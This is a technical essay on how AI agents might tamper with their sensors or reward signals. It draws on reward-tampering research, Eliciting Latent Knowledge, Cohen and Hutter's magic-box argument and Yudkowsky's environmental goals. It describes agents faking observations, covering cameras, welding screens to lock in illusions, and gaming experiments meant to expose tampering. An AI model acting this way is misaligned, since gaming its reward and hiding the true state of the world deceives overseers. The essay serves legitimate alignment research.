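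Watermarks make control worse because they push the plant away from its best settings. Weerakkody and colleagues tested them on a standard control problem in which two pumps regulate the water levels in four tanks, using watermarks that raised the control cost by between 10% and 100%. Larger watermarks made attacks easier to detect but worsened control further. Chen and colleagues treat the choice of watermark as an optimisation problem that balances detection against control performance. An agent that keeps checking whether its garden is real faces the same trade-off, because checking takes time it could spend watering.

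*Dynamic Watermarking* also covers the case where every sensor is malicious, the sensors collude, and the controller has no other source of measurements. It proves that, under appropriate conditions, any distortion the sensors can add without being exposed has an average power of zero. This means the squared size of the distortion averages to zero over time, so the sensors can mislead the controller briefly but can't maintain a false picture. The proof requires that the controller have an accurate model of how the plant responds and that the watermark be hidden from the sensors.

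Secrecy matters because a device with access to the agent's actions could calculate the right response to them. People who build illusions for robots do something like this. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) describes how researchers fooled a cleaning robot by moving a piece of cardboard to trigger its wall-contact sensor at the right moments. The robot registered the room as smaller than it was and reported that it had finished cleaning. For more elaborate illusions, the paper suggests simulating a world that responds to the robot's actions and using it to work out what each sensor should receive at each stage.

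*Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) formally defines such an illusion. The robot's internal state must be plausible, meaning consistent with the robot's own model of the world, but must not correspond to the actual state. The robot works out its position from the strength of signals from three towers, and a second agent adjusts the towers so that the robot ends up in the wrong place while its position estimate puts it at its goal. If the three signals don't fit any single position, the illusion fails.

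Medici and colleagues assume that the robot has no defences against false signals. It judges each set of readings separately. A more careful robot could compare its movements with the changes in its estimated position. If it drove one metre north and seemed to have gone three metres east, it would know that something was wrong. But if the second agent kept the estimated position at a fixed offset from the true one from the start, say ten metres to the west, every movement would shift both positions equally. The robot could not then detect the illusion by driving around and using the towers alone. It would need another source of information, such as a camera and a known landmark.

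### Why a predictor has a reason to keep track of the diamond

The argument that removal separates the real world from the illusion has a close counterpart in research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that rewards it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version where the agent interferes with the information its reward is based on. The agent does this if it changes the relation between its observations and the relevant facts beyond the range its designers intended. Taping a picture to its camera would count as tampering, for example, but turning its head would not.

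In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent on a grid can push diamonds and rocks, and its designers want it to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it visits one special tile, a fake diamond is added to its view. The fakes follow the agent wherever it goes, like pictures taped to a lens, as Everitt and colleagues put it. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four tiles of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. But if it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. Returning to the special tile enough times is therefore a removal test that always works.

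Everitt and colleagues consider Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's belief state instead of its latest observation. The belief state is the agent's internal summary of its history, which it uses to predict its next observation. If the belief state still represented the real diamonds when the agent could see only fakes, a reward based on it could be unaffected by the fakes.

They argue that representing the real diamonds helps a model trained to predict the agent's observations. The agent's first observations are uncorrupted, so it can find out where the diamonds are. If it later corrupts its observations, it can also restore them. The model has to predict what the agent will see after restoring them, and that depends on where the real diamonds are. A model that no longer represented the real diamonds would predict well while the observations were corrupted but badly after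 they were restored.

In the screen example, such a model would give "remove, see no diamond" the same probability for the real diamond and the screened empty room. The correct probability is 0 for the real diamond and p for the screened empty room.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make a similar argument about the moment when a camera is tampered with. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and uses a model to predict what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. They argue that if a sequence includes tampering with the camera, the model must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show in place of the room.

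Because of this, representing the screen helps the model predict what the camera will show, but representing the diamond may not. If the camera will never show the real room again, its pictures will be the same whether the diamond stays or a thief takes it, so the model can predict them perfectly without tracking the diamond. The diamond is relevant to future observations only because the camera might be restored, a possibility that Everitt and colleagues rely on.

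A model trained to predict future observations has a reason to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. The observation only has to be possible, so the agent doesn't have to plan to remove the fakes. But if no available action would ever reveal the diamond, then by this argument the model has no reason to keep track of it.

Even if removing the device would reveal the truth, the agent may not know the truth beforehand. The agent on the grid can know where the diamonds are because it saw them before it put up the fakes and remembers doing so. An agent that has always been behind a screen someone else put up has no such memory. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state can contain only what the agent can infer from its history. This agent therefore has to rely on its prior beliefs until it tries to remove the screen. Even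 when the belief state represents the diamonds, someone still has to write a reward function that interprets it correctly.

### When the removal test goes wrong

After publishing *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center considered whether people could expose tampering by running new experiments, perhaps with help from another AI system. For example, an AI might explain how to build an X-ray machine that would show the vault to be empty. The center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several ways this could fail.

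There may be no experiment that works. The sensors that record its result may also have been compromised, in a way that no sequence of actions could fix. The post gives the delusion box as an example, although the agent in Ring and Orseau's version can switch the box off at any step. The tampering may also affect the means of carrying out the experiment, so that a person who believes they are removing the screen is not removing it. In both cases p is 0, even if the experimenter thinks it is higher.

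An experiment can also produce false evidence of tampering. Suppose an AI system proposes a procedure that makes the sensor read "no diamond" in every room. Someone who tried it in the vault might conclude that the diamond was fake. In the table, this procedure would be a column of zeros, which doesn't separate any of the rows. A reading of "no diamond" is evidence of an illusion only if it would have been less likely with a real diamond. The experimenter needs to know what the procedure would do in a room that hasn't been tampered with, and may not be able to tell if a much more capable system designed it. Actually removing the device can mislead too, if the removal changes what the device was hiding.

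One possible solution is to look at how long it takes to produce evidence of tampering. If undoing existing tampering is quicker than tampering from scratch, people could treat a room as suspicious whenever a short sequence of actions makes it look bad. The Alignment Research Center replies with a hypothetical case in which 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Simple tampering that took 200 steps then takes 10 steps to undo, which is quick enough to expose it. But tampering that took 2,200 steps takes 210 steps to undo, which is longer than the 200 steps needed to fake the evidence in an honest room, so the room with the most tampering would look safer than the honest one.

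The two rooms would still belong to different predictive classes, because the 210 steps that expose the tampering in one would have a different result in the other. The proposed rule does not capture this difference because it compares the length of the shortest sequence that exposes tampering in each room, while predictive equivalence compares the results of the same sequence in both.

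## Do the predictions also say which world is better?

Predictive equivalence puts a room with a real diamond and an empty room behind a removable screen in different classes, but it gives no reason to prefer either class, so someone has to attach values to them. Predictions alone may not be able to express the value a person has in mind. Even when they can, they can equally well express other values under which the illusion counts as a success, and those values may also fit everything the agent has seen.

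### When a reward is a weighted sum of predictions

In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Andrea Baisero and Christopher Amato asked when a reward that depends on the latent state can be calculated from predictions. They use the *outcome vector* of a test, which lists the test's probability from each latent state. In the diamond example, the test "look and read 'diamond'" has the outcome vector (1, 0, 1, 1), with one entry per row of the table. The diamond's value can be listed the same way, as (1, 0, 1, 0), because the diamond is present only in the first and third states.

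They prove that a reward can be written exactly as a weighted sum of predictions if and only if its list of values is a weighted sum of outcome vectors, or in linear algebra terms, lies in the *span* of those vectors. If the reward also depends on the agent's action, the condition applies to each action separately.

The condition is enough because expected reward and test predictions are averages over the same beliefs. Suppose the agent gives each latent state s a probability b(s). It expects a reward of Σ b(s)R(s), and it predicts that test q will succeed with probability Σ b(s)u(s), where u is the outcome vector of q. If R is a weighted sum of outcome vectors, the expected reward is the same weighted sum of predictions, whatever the agent believes.

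The condition is necessary if the formula has to work for every belief the agent might start with. An agent that always gives even odds to a state worth 1 and a state worth 0 could use the constant 0.5, even if no test could distinguish the two states. But that constant would be wrong for an agent that started knowing which state it was in.

This condition is stricter than giving equivalent states equal value. Imagine a sealed box that holds a coin showing heads, a coin showing tails, or a coin that a spring will toss when the lid opens. The chance of seeing heads on opening the box is 1, 0 or 0.5, so the three states are in three different classes. A weighted sum of predictions must still value the coin on the spring at the average of the other two. An agent at even odds between heads and tails makes the same predictions as an agent that is certain about the spring, so no function of predictions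 can assign them different values. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* imposes the same restriction for this reason. A reward that broke it would depend on something in the model that no observation could reveal.

Formulas more complicated than weighted sums don't always help. Baisero and Amato describe an agent that gets the same observation whatever it does. It always predicts that observation with probability 1, so no function of its predictions can match a reward that changes with the latent state.

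### A corridor where predictions lose the task

In their main example, which involves no illusion, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of five squares, with a loading bay at one end and an unloading bay at the other. It earns a reward when it is at the loading bay without a load or at the unloading bay with one. It can see whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load.

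The five squares, each with or without a load, make ten latent states. The load never affects what the agent sees, so the states form five pairs with identical predictions, and five core tests are enough to predict every observation. But the reward depends on the load at the two ends of the corridor. The best weighted sum of predictions gives 0.5 at either end, with or without a load.

This changes what the agent should do. Under the true reward, it should shuttle between the two ends. Under the approximate reward, it should go to one end and stay there, because staying gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while shuttling gives 0.5 only every fourth step. In simulations scored by the true reward, the policy based on the approximate reward received 0.6 per episode, compared with 1.2 for moving at random and 4.5 for the true optimum.

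The agent may know from its history whether it has a load. If it has just come from the loading bay, for example, it must have one. An agent that keeps only its predictions loses this knowledge. Such an agent would also forget that it had watched a thief take the diamond, if someone then welded a screen over its only sensor. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* allows for "semi-instrumental" rewards, which depend on the remembered history as well as on the present state. An agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate such a reward again.

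Baisero and Amato checked 63 standard problems, mostly from a well-known repository, and found that 8 failed the condition. In each of the 8, the approximate reward was wrong somewhere by at least half the size of the largest true reward. They could compute optimal policies for six of the eight, and in five of these the approximate reward led to a worse policy. In the sixth, every policy scored the same, including the random one. These are test problems for planning algorithms, so the failure rate here is weak evidence of how often the condition would fail when someone is trying to deceive the agent.

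The proposed remedy is to add expected rewards to the list of predictions. Each entry is now the probability of a test's observations multiplied by the reward expected for one more action taken after the test. The list also includes a fictional action that always earns a reward of 1, so an entry that ends with it is an ordinary prediction. Planning with this longer list gave policies as good as the true optimum in all six problems.

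The agent doesn't have to observe these rewards while it is acting, but the designer has to supply them when building the model. For the welded screen, the designer would enter 1 for the real diamond and 0 for the illusion, even though the predicted observations are the same for both. The remedy can therefore represent a preference that predictions can't, but the designer still has to choose which preference to enter.

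### The price of a diamond

With a removable screen, predictions alone are enough to express the diamond's value. "Look" gives the outcome vector (1, 0, 1, 1) and "remove" gives (1, 0, 1, 1 − p), where p is the chance that one attempt takes the screen off. Suppose the value is a times the first prediction plus b times the second. A real diamond should be worth 1, so a + b = 1. The illusion should be worth 0, so a + b(1 − p) = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives bp = 1, and therefore

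value = (1 − 1/p) × P(diamond | look) + (1/p) × P(diamond | remove).

The empty room without a screen gets 0 because both its predictions are 0. The formula can also be read as correcting appearances. It starts with the chance of seeing a diamond by looking and subtracts the drop in that chance that an attempt at removal would cause. It multiplies the drop by 1/p because a single attempt exposes only a fraction p of illusions.

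The weights are −1 and 2 when p = 0.5, but −99 and 100 when p = 0.01. In the second case, the correct prediction for "remove" behind the screen is 0.99. An agent that rounds this up to 1, an error of one percentage point, will value the empty room at −99 + 100 = 1, exactly as much as a real diamond.

Longer tests need gentler weights. If the agent tries to remove the screen n times and then checks the last reading, the chance of exposing the illusion is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which takes the place of p in the formula:

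| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Weight on "look" | Weight on "remove" | Value of the illusion if the removal prediction is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −99 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.58 | 1.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 300 | −0.05 | 1.05 | 0.01 |

The last column makes longer tests look better than they are, because predicting the result of 300 attempts to within 0.01 is harder than predicting the result of one. If the agent's model puts p at 0.005 when it is really 0.01, and the weights are correct, the illusion is worth 0.5 on the one-attempt formula and 0.18 on the 300-attempt formula. If the model assumes the screen never comes off, the illusion is worth 1 however long the test is.

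A theorem in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* guarantees that, for rewards of this kind, the agent can run an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. The estimate applies to the state at the start of the experiment, which matters if the experiment disturbs what it measures. The essay's example is an agent shaping scrap metal into paperclips inside a shuttered box. Opening the shutter lets the agent see the metal but ruins the metal's shape.

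For the diamond with p = 0.01, one such experiment is to look, then try once to remove the screen. The agent records 1 if both readings are "diamond", 0 if neither is, and −99 if the diamond disappears. A real diamond always scores 1. An illusion scores 1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the other 1%, which averages 0. The estimate is unbiased, but in any one experiment an illusion will almost certainly score as well as a real diamond.

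At p = 0, "look" and "remove" have the same outcome vector, so the exact formula no longer works. Baisero and Amato show how to find the weighted sum with the smallest squared error, counting every latent state equally. This sum gives 0 to the open empty room and the same number to the other three states, since their predictions are identical. Two of those three contain a diamond, so the real diamond and the illusion both get 2/3.

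That figure depends on how the modeller counts states. If the model included a second make of screen in front of an empty room, with the same predictions as the first, the four matching states would contain two diamonds and the best fit would be 1/2, even though nothing about the diamond or the evidence had changed. Weighting the states by the agent's prior beliefs would be more sensible, but that would just give the prior probability that a room that looks like this contains a diamond.

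### Many values fit the same experience

Even when p is above 0, nobody has to choose the weights that make the illusion worthless. A value function equal to P(diamond | look) is also a weighted sum of predictions, with weights 1 and 0. It depends only on predictive classes, is simpler, and gives the illusion a value of 1.

Now suppose the agent has only ever been in rooms without a screen, and has learned that those with a diamond are worth 1 and those without are worth 0. For any number w, the formula

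value = w × P(diamond | look) + (1 − w) × P(diamond | remove)

fits all of this experience, because the two predictions are equal in every room without a screen. The formulas differ only about the illusion, which they value at 1 − p(1 − w). Setting w = 1 makes it as good as a diamond, and w = 1 − 1/p makes it worthless. A still lower w makes it worse than an empty room, which might suit someone who minds being fooled. The removal test makes it possible to give the illusion a value of its own, but that value can be anything.

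*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses the general problem, in which a reward is defined for some states and has to be extended to the rest. It suggests preferring the extension with the smallest slope, suitably defined, or the one with the shortest description, and warns that the first rule often does not give a unique answer. Neither rule looks promising for the diamond. Choosing w to minimise the sum of the squared weights gives each test a weight of 0.5, so the illusion is worth 1 − p/2, or 0.995 when p = 0.01. A preference for short descriptions favours "whatever the sensor shows" over a formula containing −99 and 100.

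### The magic box

One labelled illusion would be enough to find w, the only unknown number left, if the agent knew what the label meant. For example, if someone showed the agent an empty room behind a screen and marked it as worth 0, only w = 1 − 1/p would fit. But the agent would also have to interpret the mark, which brings back the problem Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne raise in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, that no observation can settle what a reward stands for.

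Cohen and Hutter explain the problem with a thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which number future rewards will match, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, so the agent would stop believing that rewards follow the box and start to maximise the number its camera sees.

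The paper never fools the agent. The agent put it there and can take it away, so it can always test for the paper by removing it, and its predictions for a covered box and an uncovered one are correct. Its experiment correctly shows which rewards it will receive. But the designers' intentions would be the same whatever the result, so the result is not evidence about what they intended.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the assumptions behind this argument. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing the value of information. It must not start out finding the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis, and it must be able to test them easily. Cohen also assumes that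 an agent could gain enough power to secure its reward permanently, but this affects how dangerous the outcome is, not which hypothesis the agent adopts.

He doesn't think these assumptions always hold. He has designed an agent that doesn't plan in the way the second one requires, though he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that do. The assumption about plausibility fails for a chess program. "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and that someone could interfere with, and it is hard to see how a program could test the difference by moving pawns. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work can add the camera hypothesis with little extra complexity.

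One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagines doing this with a button. The agent could then keep the camera hypothesis with a small change: rewards match what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. In the diamond example, an agent could similarly learn that a reading is worthless when someone has marked it as false, and still value every illusion that nobody has marked. Cohen thinks this kind of training might still help, because each exception makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, and he would like people to investigate the idea.

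The argument applies to agents that learn what to value from a signal. A designer who knew p could write the weights −99 and 100 directly into the agent, so it would have no signal to interpret. But that designer would already have decided which world was better and which action revealed it.

### Pointing at a cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, proposed making an agent's goal one of the hidden causes of its observations. In *Environmental goals*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, he imagines that we want an agent to put an apricot on a plate. The agent has a video feed of the room, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. The agent could also get the reward by making a fake apricot or taking control of the button.

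He turns this into a toy problem with variables E₁ to Eₙ for the state of the environment, where E₁ stands for the apricot being on the plate. In the first phase of training, limits on the agent's actions keep some of the other variables at zero, and the reward always equals E₁. A later phase removes the limits, and the agent can then get the reward more easily by changing those other variables. He expects an agent trained by current methods to put out apricots at first and then switch to changing the other variables. An agent that solved the problem would use its new freedom to provide apricots more effectively.

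The limited phase corresponds to the rooms without a screen. There, "an apricot is on the plate" and "the reward arrives" are true at exactly the same times, as the predictions for "look" and "remove" are equal in every open room. Yudkowsky's approach, causal identification, tries to separate the two statements using a causal model of the environment. It has to pick out E₁ uniquely while the agent is not interfering with the signals, and produce an agent that keeps pursuing E₁ once it can break the link between E₁ and anything it senses.

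A learner that tries to predict rewards accurately won't necessarily pick out E₁. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects in front of a webcam and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry. The causal chain runs from the strawberry to her eyes, her judgement and then the button. At one point she slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is in front of the webcam. Unlike a theory of strawberries, a theory of what makes the button go down can explain that label. Concepts closer to the button generally predict the labels better, because they include the influence of strawberries along with every mistake.

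Experiments make this worse because, as with the magic box, more experience takes the agent further from what its designers meant. If a capable agent fools the observer with a plastic strawberry, she presses the button and the agent's data favour "whatever makes her press it". If the agent presses the button itself, its data favour "whatever presses the button".

Yudkowsky therefore considers restricting the kinds of explanation the agent may use, such as requiring the learning algorithm to relate the label directly to the object on the pedestal, without modelling the observer or the button. He worries that the learned concept of a strawberry could become complicated enough to contain an implicit model of how the observer reacts, which would bring back the excluded explanation. Still, he thinks the problem may be solvable, perhaps by limiting how complicated the concept can become. Such restrictions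 deliberately give up some accuracy in predicting the labels to get a better target, so the target can't have come from predictive accuracy alone.

### A fragile diamond

Suppose instead that the agent already has a perfect list of predictions for every test. To check whether causal identification would then find the diamond, we can add one more latent state to the example. In this state the sensor is open and the diamond is real, but the diamond is so fragile that each attempt at "remove" shatters it with probability p.

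If the agent looks, it reads "diamond" every time. If it tries "remove", the reading changes permanently to "no diamond" with probability p. The predictions are the same for the empty room behind a screen. The action destroys the diamond in one room and reveals that the other room was already empty, but no sequence of looks and removals can tell the two apart. Both states therefore belong to the same predictive class, although the room with the diamond should be worth 1 and the empty room 0.

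With the fragile diamond included, the value no longer satisfies Baisero and Amato's condition, even when p is above 0. The formula derived above would make the fragile diamond worthless. The exact result in the four-state example depended on the model's assumption that trying to remove a screen never harms the diamond.

Causal models can represent the difference. In one model, "remove" affects what stands between the diamond and the sensor, and in the other it affects the diamond. Someone who has handled both screens and diamonds will find the first model much more plausible, and causal identification can use such background knowledge. An agent with more actions might also be able to tell the two states apart, for example by weighing the room. But with only these two actions, both models make the same predictions, so the choice between them has to come from what the agent or its designer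 assumed beforehand.

Yudkowsky also describes a way to train an agent to avoid tampering without first identifying the goal. The agent gradually gains new actions that make it easier to fake the reward. At first, a second signal marks each fake. Later, the trainers switch off that signal to see whether the agent has learned to avoid fakes in general. He thinks this is closer to something people could try with existing methods, but he suspects that it may only teach the agent not to interfere with its own senses. If someone else tampered with the reward button, he would have more confidence in an agent that had identified the apricot. An agent that had merely learned not to put up screens might likewise accept a screen that someone else had put up.

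### Matching a description to the model

Another approach starts by describing the thing itself. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program would look for whatever in its learned model fits this description. A picture of a diamond on a screen wouldn't count, because it contains no such atoms, and neither would a shattered diamond's empty pedestal.

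This description mentions no observations, so it can distinguish two states in the same class, such as the fragile diamond, which has the right atoms, and the screened empty room, which doesn't. For the same reason, the answer depends on the designer's description and the parts the model happens to have, not on predictions. A model could predict every reading correctly using an entry for "what the sensor would show" and no carbon atoms, and the search would then find nothing to match. The search could also find a false match if the screen's computer produced its picture by simulating a diamond atom by atom, since the simulation might contain the right pattern of relations.

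Few things people value are as easy to define as diamond. *The Pointers Problem* traces several apparently different failures to the fact that people's utility depends on latent variables, things in their own models of the world that they don't observe directly. Matching then has to connect parts of a person's model to parts of the agent's, and the person may not be able to describe the parts in either model.

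Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers using an explanation in place of a description. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. Scientists might often see one pattern of readings, A, followed by another, B, and explain both by a passing glider. They could then define a glider detector that accepts an A-B pattern only if that explanation accounts for it, and rejects the same pattern if it arose by coincidence or through some other mechanism. This approach is intended to distinguish observations caused by people who really are safe from observations caused by tampered sensors.

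In the room, such a detector would accept a "diamond" reading caused in the usual way, by a diamond in front of the sensor, and reject the same reading caused by a screen. Unlike correcting the agent with a button, this wouldn't require a labelled example of an illusion. But the detector would need access to the mechanism in the agent's model, and two models with identical predictions can have different mechanisms. Someone would also have to decide which differences between mechanisms matter. A diamond seen in a mirror also causes the reading in an unusual way, but most people would still count it as a diamond.

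*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle about methods that promise to extend a narrow set of examples correctly to every new case. If the examples contain only answers to factual questions, and extending them correctly requires an understanding of human values, where did the information about those values come from? A commenter answered that it came from the assumption that a true boundary exists between right and wrong cases. But many boundaries fit a finite set of examples, so even if a true one exists, the learner still needs a reason to prefer one of them. In the rooms without a screen, every value of w gives the same boundary.

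## Which actions must be counted, and do learned models keep the distinction?

The agent in the diamond room had two actions, "look" and "remove". If it could only look, the real diamond and the screened empty room would be in the same predictive class, so whether the illusion differs from reality depends on which actions are available. Predictive equivalence covers every possible sequence of actions, but "possible" could mean what the agent will do, what it could do now, or what it might become able to do.

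### Will do, could do, might become able to do

Ordinary bisimulation compares two states under every action, including bad ones that no sensible agent would choose. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) defines an on-policy version that compares only the rewards and next states that a particular policy produces. Castro wanted to prevent actions that nobody would take from making states count as different, though he grants that the more pessimistic comparison over every action is desirable when someone needs a guarantee of safe behaviour.

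Oddly, this reading lets an agent that values classes make an empty room as good as a diamond just by deciding not to check. An agent that is content with the picture never tries to remove the screen, so the empty room falls into the same class as the real diamond. The two would be in different classes again if the agent resolved to check.

If we count every action the agent could take now, its intentions no longer matter. A test can be a long sequence of these actions, so this reading covers more than it may seem to. If there is a screwdriver in a drawer, the agent can already run the test "open the drawer, take the screwdriver, undo the screws, look". So the room with the screen is in a different class from the room with the real diamond, even while the screwdriver is still in the drawer.

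The broadest reading also counts abilities that the agent can't gain through its own present actions, such as a second camera that an engineer might fit one day, and it is unclear where to stop. If every physically possible instrument counted, almost any physical difference would show up on some test, and the classes would nearly match the latent states. But the agent would need predictions for instruments that nobody has built.

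### When the agent gains or loses a tool

If the screen is welded on, "remove" never works, and the two states belong to the same class. Giving the agent a cutting torch that always gets through adds a column to the table of predictions. The two states differ in that column, so their class splits in two. A new action can split classes but never merge them, because states that already differ on some test still differ on it.

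Nothing in the room has changed. Yet if the old class was worth 1, the empty room was worth 1 before the torch arrived. Afterwards, a utility function that suits someone who wants a diamond would make it worth 0. That person would say the room was worthless all along and the torch only made it possible to find out.

Losing an ability causes more trouble. Suppose an empty room has a removable screen in front of it that shows a diamond, and the agent can weld the screen in place. Before the agent welds it, the room is in a different class from one with a real diamond, so the utility function can value it at 0. Afterwards, every test has the same probability as it would with a real diamond, so the utility function must value the room at 1. An agent that judges each state by its class at the time therefore has a reason to weld the screen.

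A designer could avoid both changes by fixing the list of actions in advance and keeping "cut" on it even when the agent has no torch. The prediction for "cut" would then describe what the agent would see if it had one. The welded empty room would stay worthless, but that would depend on a test the agent can't perform, so the designer's model would have to supply the result. In practice, this is close to valuing the latent state directly.

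### A model of what the agent actually does

Baltieri and colleagues determine how much a model can omit if it covers only what the agent does. Their unrestricted environment model allows for any future actions, as predictive equivalence does. Their restricted model considers only continuations that have positive probability when a given policy acts in a given environment. After any other action, it returns a failure symbol from then on.

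The restricted model excludes actions that the agent physically can't perform and actions to which the agent's policy gives probability zero. It therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that can't remove a screen from one that won't. It includes any action with positive probability, however small.

They prove that the joint process, the stream of actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together, determines the whole restricted model. The joint process gives the probability that, after a history h, the agent will take action a and see o. Dividing by the probability that it takes a gives the prediction for o:

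P(o | h, a) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h).

Two histories with the same joint future therefore have the same restricted state, and the restricted model needs at most one more state than the joint model, to represent failures. If the agent never takes action a, the formula would divide by zero, and the agent's behaviour alone doesn't determine what it would have seen had it taken a.

Their example has one hidden bit. The action "reset" replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, say one in five.

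If the agent resets and reads 1, it should believe with probability 0.8 that the bit is 1. Each further hold that reads 1 multiplies the odds by four, so this probability rises to 0.94, then 0.98, and never reaches 1. The chance that the next hold reads 1 rises with it, from 0.68 to 0.76 to 0.79. Because each of these histories gives a different prediction, the unrestricted model must distinguish them all, so it needs infinitely many states even though the bit has only two values.

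Now give the agent a fixed routine. It resets and then holds once. If that hold reads 1, it holds once more, and then it resets again. It never holds more than twice in a row, so the joint process has only five states:

| Next action | Readings since the last reset | Belief that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Any | Irrelevant | 0.50 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
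| First hold | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Second hold | 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Second hold | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The restricted model has these five states and the failure state. It saves space by merging histories in the first row. Another hold would read 1 with probability 0.50 if the agent has read 1 and then 0 since the last reset, and with probability 0.24 if it has read 0 both times. But the agent always resets at this point, so the restricted model puts both histories in the same state.

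We can infer that the same could happen with a screen, though Baltieri and colleagues don't discuss illusions. If an agent only ever looks, it reads "diamond" every time in both the real room and the screened one, and "remove" leads to the failure symbol in both. A model fitted to this agent's experience may therefore merge the two rooms while predicting that experience perfectly. It might still distinguish them by generalising, for example from other rooms where screens came off.

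If an agent behind a screen occasionally tried to remove it, the agent's data would include observations that distinguish the illusion from reality, but very few. If it tried once every thousand steps and each attempt had a 1% chance of success, it would wait about 100,000 steps on average for the first such observation.

### What learned models keep

Experiments on simulated robots show that a model can predict familiar behaviour well and still be wrong about other actions. Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, trained small models on demonstrations of an expert pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. Some models also saw simulated branches in which the robot took randomly altered versions of the expert's actions. On the expert's own actions in new demonstrations, both kinds predicted about equally well, with normalised errors of 0.011 and 0.012. Under random actions, the demonstration-only models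 had an error of 0.025 in predicting the block, slightly worse than the 0.023 from assuming that the robot did nothing. The models that also saw branches had an error of 0.007. The branches also took the robot into new states, so the variety of actions may not explain all of the improvement.

A larger model can go wrong by mostly ignoring the action. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks. To test whether it used the actions, they shuffled them between examples and measured how much worse its predictions became. On ten new tasks, shuffling multiplied the error by only 1.12. They then trained the model further on 50 recordings per task, which made it more sensitive to actions. Shuffling now multiplied the error by 1.55 after training on recordings of an agent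 that did nothing, 2.00 with random actions and 2.42 with people playing.

*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to the case of a screen. In one of its tasks, a robot pushes an object that may be hidden from its camera, so two different pushes can produce the same picture but leave the object in different places. Zhou and Zhang say a model shows "counterfactual collapse" when it predicts plausible pictures but merges actions with different results.

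Zhou and Zhang measure how reliably a model's internal predictions differ more between actions with different outcomes than between actions with the same outcome. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the pushing task, a model trained mainly to reconstruct images scored 0.61, and the best of the five standard models scored 0.71. Training on pairs of futures that look alike but end differently raised the score to 0.84 and the robot's success rate from 65% to 75%.

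In these experiments, the outcome labels came from the simulator's hidden state. To train a model on illusions in the same way, someone would need to know what was behind the screen or have recordings of the screen being removed.

### When good performance requires the distinction

An agent might still have to distinguish illusion from reality to do well at its tasks. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several results of this kind, called selection theorems. They apply to tasks in which the agent bets on tests. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether the actions will produce observations in that set. The environment then runs the actions whichever way the agent bet.

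If the test succeeds with probability p, the better bet wins with probability 0.5 + m, where the *margin* m is the distance between p and 0.5. The agent's *regret* is the fraction of this best possible chance that it gives up. If it makes the worse bet with probability w, its regret is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Always betting the wrong way gives a regret of 0.67 when the margin is 0.25, but only 0.04 when the margin is 0.01. Low regret therefore shows that the agent usually bets correctly on tests with large margins, but it shows very little about tests that are close to a coin toss.

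The theorem about memory concerns two histories that end with the same observation. Suppose some test has a probability of at least 0.5 + g after one history and at most 0.5 − g after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it bets the same way, and its chances of betting wrongly in the two cases add up to 1. Its average regret on this test is then at least 2g/(1 + 2g), which is one third for g = 0.25. If such cases make up a tenth of the evaluation, having the same memory after both histories in every case adds at least one thirtieth to the agent's overall regret, so an agent with less regret than that must remember the two histories differently in at least some cases.

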